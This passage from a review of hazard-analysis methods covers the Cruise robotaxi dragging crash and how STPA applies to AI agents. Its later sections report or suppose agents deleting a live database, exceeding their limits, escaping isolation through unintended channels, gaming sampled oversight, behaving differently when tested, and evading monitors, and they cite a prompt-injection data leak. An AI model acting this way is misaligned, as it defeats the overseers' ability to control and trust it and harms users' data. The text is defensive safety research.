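| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The taxi used a neural network to predict where other road users would go. The network predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the taxi sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, so the taxi did not slow down.

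Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion, in its summary, that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds before she landed. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterwards.

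The taxi drove on because of two mistakes. Its collision detection system used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the taxi had been hit. At that moment, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the system wrongly located her beside the taxi. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made it look for another place to stop.

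A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. The taxi stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or a software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

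More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. According to the investigation that Cruise commissioned, its staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, says the defect could wrongly make a vehicle try to pull over after a crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging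 Mishap* (2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

### Would an analysis have predicted the crash?

An STPA of this taxi would probably have had a row for the command "pull over after a collision". An analyst going through the four types of unsafe control action would ask when this command is dangerous, and one fairly obvious answer is when somebody is under the car. The analyst would then ask how the controller could detect whether anyone is there, and would learn that it relied on tracking data from before the impact and that the lidar had blind spots close to the car and under it.

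That is enough to justify a constraint that after hitting something that may be a person, the car must not move until someone has checked. Remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for them in such cases.

An analyst would not have needed to foresee the collision with the Nissan to consider the hazard of a person under the taxi. STPA assumes a worst-case environment, and a person can end up under a car in many ways, such as by falling off a bicycle. Some Cruise staff, however, called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the taxi to track a pedestrian through such a collision. An analyst would probably also have questioned a car that accelerates towards someone in a crosswalk.

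Other causes would have been harder to identify in advance. A team might well have listed "the map is wrong" but connected it with blocked traffic instead of an injured pedestrian. Very likely, no one would have predicted that a raised leg could make a frontal impact look like a side impact.

All of this is easy to work out after reading the investigation. Anyone who knows about the crash will look first at the pull-over command, but analysts in 2022 would have had to pick it out from everything else the taxi could do. The STPA of the software that reads managers' reports produced 155 scenarios, and a driverless taxi is much more complicated than that software.

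Hindsight also makes vague entries look like good predictions. For example, "The controller has a false belief about its surroundings" fits both this crash and the one in Tempe. If such an entry counts as a hit, almost any list will seem to have predicted almost any accident, and nobody counts the entries that never come true.

A team that identified the right hazard might still have dismissed it. Pulling over was a safety measure, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for taxis that blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Engineers would have had to weigh those frequent problems against a rare one that some of their colleagues thought unrealistic. Cruise's own analysts may have identified the hazard, but the published reports don't show whether they did, because both investigations excluded the company's safety processes.

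A fair test would need a list of hazards written and dated before the crash, and a rule, fixed in advance, for how closely an entry must match the accident.

### Naming a danger and finding the error

If Cruise's engineers had listed the hazard "the taxi moves off with a person underneath", they would have identified a situation in which an error is dangerous. But they would not have learned that their software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact when the lidar lost sight of most of the body. To discover that, they would have had to throw a dummy into the taxi's path, in a simulator or on a track, and observe what the software did.

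Testers would also have had to continue the test after the impact. In an ordinary pedestrian test, the result is clear once the car has stopped or hit the dummy. A tester who ended the run there would have recorded a collision but missed the taxi driving off again. The hazard analysis would have given the tester a reason to continue the run.

The methods differ in which of these jobs they can do:

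| Method | Names a dangerous situation | Finds that this network errs in it |
|---|---|---|
| STPA, HAZOP and FMEA | Yes | No |
| A system model in SysML | No, but it links the situation to requirements and tests | No |
| Tests on held-out data | No, because someone has to choose what to measure | Yes, with a failure rate |
| Searches in a simulator | Partly, because engineers choose the conditions and define what counts as danger | Yes, if the simulator is accurate enough |
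| RL-STPA | Yes | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| Records from vehicles in service | Sometimes | Yes, but possibly only after someone is hurt |

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, needed both hazard analysis and testing. Participants in a risk workshop identified missed pedestrians as a hazard, but only testing could reveal the problem with the construction worker. The delivery drone's tests depended on its hazard analysis, because near misses in the simulator counted as failures only after the analysis had set a minimum distance.

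Ten of the 13 analyses in the first table only identify dangerous situations. That can be enough when the remedy doesn't depend on what the network does. For example, a rule that the taxi must wait for a person to check would have prevented the dragging even if nobody had discovered the problem with the raised leg. But to improve the network, developers also need to know what it gets wrong.

### An experiment that would measure both

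As of late 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that tests hazard analysis on a learned system with planted faults or with independent teams, though such an experiment would not be especially hard to design.

Researchers could build a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and plant 20 hazards in it. Some would be mismatches between components, such as a brake controller that waits for less time than the detector's longest gap. Others would come from training, for example from removing everyone in a dark coat from the training pictures. The network might still recognise people in dark coats, so the researchers would have to confirm in simulation that each planted hazard can lead to a collision.

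They would then randomly assign teams of three engineers to one of three groups. Teams in the first group would use STPA, teams in the second would use FMEA, and teams in the third could work however they liked. The third group would show how much a fresh look achieves without a prescribed method. Every team would get the same design documents and 40 hours.

Each team would have to describe the conditions and dangerous behaviour for every hazard on its list precisely enough for someone to simulate them. Judges who did not know which method the team had used would match the entries with the planted hazards. The researchers would then simulate the unmatched entries. Any that led to a collision would count as real hazards that the researchers had overlooked, and the rest would count as false alarms. This would avoid a problem with expert benchmarks, where a team can lose marks for listing a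 real hazard that the experts missed.

Suppose one team lists 60 hazards. The list includes 12 of the 20 planted hazards, or 60 percent, and simulations confirm 10 of the other 48. The remaining 38 count as false alarms, although a few may be real, because a simulation can fail to produce the conditions that trigger a hazard.

As described so far, the experiment measures only how well teams name dangers. In the next part, each team would get the trained network and 10,000 simulated runs, and would have to show the network failing. The researchers would score this part separately because a team might correctly name poor light as a danger and then spend all its runs on people in pale clothing.

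The number of teams matters more than the number of hazards, because some teams will be better than others. Suppose STPA teams find 12 planted hazards on average and FMEA teams find nine, while individual teams typically differ from their group's average by about three. With 16 teams in each group, the experiment would have nearly a four in five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The three groups would need 144 engineers working a total of 5,760 hours for the first part alone, or about three years of one person's working time. That would be expensive for a university, but not for the driverless car industry.

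The main weakness is that researchers can plant only hazards they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than the ones that cause real accidents. A company could help by supplying the design of an abandoned prototype and a sealed list of the faults its engineers discovered later. The teams could not have read about those faults, and nobody would have invented them for the test.

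## Do the methods carry over to general-purpose models and AI agents?

Most of the learned components described so far have one job, such as finding pedestrians or steering a drone around trees. A single large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) can draft a letter, summarise a contract or write software, depending on what someone asks. Developers also use these models to build agents, which are programs in which the model works towards a goal in repeated steps. At each step the model can call a tool, such as an email account or a database, and it reads the result before choosing the next step.

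### What changes for the analyst

An analyst cannot say which outputs of a general-purpose model would be dangerous until somebody builds the model into a product, and the analysis then covers only that product. A good record in one product does not show that the model will be safe in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a 737 MAX subsystem's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety on the airliner. The subsystem worked differently on the airliner in important ways, but nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

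The operational design domain of a language model is also hard to write down. A light sensor could protect the braking car because engineers knew the dimmest light in which the detector had proved reliable. A language model has to handle whatever people type and every document or web page it reads, and no sensor measures how far those inputs are from its training data.

Many companies get their model from an outside supplier. They cannot inspect its training data, and the supplier may replace it with a new version. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar problem inside an AI company, where a new model changes an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model.

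Finally, an agent issues commands, like the learned drone pilot, so it is a controller as well as something its user has to control.

### A database agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to maintain its customer database. (The example is invented.) From top to bottom, the control structure is:

- **User:** gives the agent instructions, can stop it, and approves or refuses some of its commands.
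- **Agent:** turns the instructions into database commands, reads the results and reports to the user.
- **Permission check:** intercepts each command, passes it on if it is on an approved list, and otherwise asks the user.
- **Database:** carries out the commands and returns results or error messages.

The agent's process model is mostly the text available to it, which includes its instructions, its earlier commands and their results. The hazard is that customer records are missing and nobody can restore them. Two of the unsafe control actions are:

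- The agent issues a command to delete accounts when it is connected to the live database and the user meant the test copy.
- The user approves a deletion when it would remove the accounts of real customers.

Both could happen in the same few seconds. For example, a user asks the agent to clear out old test accounts. The live database and the test copy have the same name, and a forgotten setting connects the agent to the live one. Nothing in the text the agent reads shows this, so it proposes deleting every account that nobody has used for a month, which would be harmless in the test copy. The permission check shows the user the agent's summary, "remove old test accounts". The user has approved 40 harmless requests that morning and approves this one too.

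The first unsafe control action suggests a constraint on the agent's access, and the second suggests two on the permission check:

- The agent's login must not allow it to delete anything from the live database.
- The check must get the database's address and the number of affected records from the database itself, and show them to the user instead of the agent's summary.
- The check must ask the user only about commands that are hard to undo, so that requests stay rare enough for people to read them.

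Engineers can test the login and the display by typing the deletion command themselves, without running the language model at all.

A similar accident has already happened. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reported incidents, including one in July 2025 in which an agent deleted a live production database. The agent had permission to change live data, and it carried on when it should have stopped.

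### Analyses on paper

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. They covered three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

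Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours and needed no detailed information about the model. Both methods showed that a filter for removing foreign-language text might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The image generator might then be unable to illustrate them. STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late.

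Each method produced 47 items, but a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different things, so the tie does not show that the methods are equally good. Rismani and colleagues checked their findings only against the literature. This can show that other people have thought of a hazard, but it cannot confirm a new one. Anyone with access to such a filter could test the finding about new words by running a list of them through it. (A similar case study later went into PHASE, the STPA guideline by Rismani and colleagues.)

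Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In their control structure, a software engineer and an oversight team control the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. They identified eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. They then used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and condensed these into 35 types.

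In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts the agent down only after it has done harm, perhaps because the alert was waiting in a queue. The public documents suggest that a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after the agent has finished, and by then colleagues may already have merged its code.

They also tried two other methods. Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) is a way to find gaps in early descriptions of a system. Using it, they found that the public documents name someone who can allow a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can pause that use. The company may have someone who can pause it but not have disclosed this. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is a way to find ordinary variations in people's work that combine to cause trouble. For instance, reviewers who read the agent's explanation before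 its code tend to look for confirmation of the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not check whether any of this happens in practice.

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies its list of AI-related causes to an imaginary intelligence agency, where an agent reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. Supervisors check samples of the agent's decisions. In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats supervisors will sample and follows its instructions only in those. An obvious constraint would be to keep the sampling method secret from the agent. The paper calls the list straightforward to apply, but the people who applied it had also written it, and they had no real system to compare the results with.

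### From hazards to limits on tools

Some researchers have also turned the findings into rules that software can enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

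With an adapted form of STPA, Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements and translated each into a rule:

| Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|
| Emails contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user allows it | Data that are private to a recipient never flow into an email to that recipient |
| Everyone invited hears promptly about a change | One email to each person invited directly follows every change |

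A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, require it, allow it or ask the user. Its rules would cover sequences of calls, because calls that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case in which an attacker's hidden instructions made an agent read private files on the code-hosting site GitHub and then publish them.

They checked the rules in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for a violation. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is a stronger check than a comparison with the literature, but it applies to a simplified model of an agent. They had not yet built the program that intercepts real calls. The result also depends on somebody labelling private data correctly.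 Neither rule would stop the agent from moving a high-priority meeting, another risk they mention.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of their rules on a working tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. They applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 principles, each linked to the part of the code that enforces it. For example, the tool will not email a report that contains unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason.

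Tetteh and colleagues then gave the model 20 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. When its instructions included the 21 principles about how to write an analysis, its average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise the score. Specific instructions therefore seem to work better than vague ones. A fair test of STPA would compare these principles with an equally specific list written without it. They also report that an earlier improvement on a different measure disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

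### Working without a view inside the model

None of these analysts had to look inside a model, which is a considerable advantage when the company using the model can't do so and even its developers only partly understand it. The analysis can also cover the organisation. This matters because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, a safety test is of little use if managers routinely release products that fail it.

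The incident record suggests that the agent's surroundings matter a great deal. Bouke splits the probability *e* that an agent does something outside its limits on a given attempt into two factors:

$$e = a \times b$$

Here *a* is the probability that the agent tries, and *b* is the probability that its surroundings let it succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents tried something forbidden in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in 3. In another, they tried in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent. Engineers can often reduce *b* without knowing why the agent tried, for instance by restricting a login.

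In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's surroundings let it affect things outside its limits, and 19 involved an open connection out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. These figures exaggerate how often barriers fail, because companies mostly report attempts that succeed. Still, many of the failures were of a kind that an analyst could look for without understanding the model.

One incident fits STPA's class of control-path failures. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could not complete a task within its limits. It issued a command to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, identifies a recurring failure to specify when and how an agent should stop or hand over to a person.

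### Can anyone list everything an agent might do?

An STPA covers the commands that analysts have listed. A brake controller has only a few, but an agent with access to a computer's command line can run almost any program and write new ones. Carlucci and colleagues deal with this in a single row of their table, where the agent "executes shell commands that exceed scope of assigned task". That row covers every such command, including deleting a database or emailing its contents to a stranger, but it is so broad that it gives an engineer very little to test.

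The control structure may not stay fixed either. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines five levels of agency. At the highest level, the system creates its own control structure and objectives while it runs, so an analyst's diagram of that structure could be out of date within minutes.

Analysts can partly avoid the problem by constraining what the agent can affect. There are countless ways to write a deletion command, but all of them fail if the agent's login cannot delete live records. This works only if the analysts have thought of everything that needs protecting. In seven incidents in Bouke's audit, several agents communicated through channels that nobody had meant to provide, such as a dormant public wiki and file-hosting sites. A list of forbidden channels would probably have missed these. A short list of permitted connections would have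 been safer if somebody enforced it, but it would have made the agents less useful.

Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a specific task because they think it is too hard to write precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones. This restriction seems reasonable for a company that wants a calendar assistant. The supplier of the underlying model has a harder problem, since it can analyse its own organisation but not every product its customers might build.

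### What if the model behaves differently in tests?

The pedestrian detector responds to a given picture the same way on a test track as on the road, but a language model may recognise a test from the wording or the setting and respond differently. In three of the intrusions Bouke describes, Google's Gemini model broke into real systems during an evaluation, then stopped once it recognised the target was real. A model could also do the opposite, behaving well in tests and badly in use. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, even 30,000 clean trials may reveal very little about how it will behave for customers.

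Analysts can include this problem in STPA as a loss scenario, although doing so does not fix the tests. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* treats it as a fault in the supervisors' process model, because the supervisors wrongly believe that testing has shown the AI model to be safe. The useful response is to add constraints that do not depend on the AI model behaving well, such as the restricted database login. A rule that the agent must report its own mistakes does not qualify, because it works only if the agent complies.

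This reply is weaker if the agent looks for ways around the constraints. Carlucci and colleagues warn that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is a poor guide to an agent that adapts to evade monitoring. An analyst using STPA can assume a hostile agent, but still has to find the gaps in the constraints before the agent does.

The paper on loss of control leaves open whether its approach would work for AI much more capable than people. If nobody could control such a system, no control structure would be adequate. According to the paper, trying to draw one could still help designers realise this and decide not to build the system. This benefit depends on analysts being able to tell an adequate control structure from one that only looks adequate on paper, which none of these studies tested.
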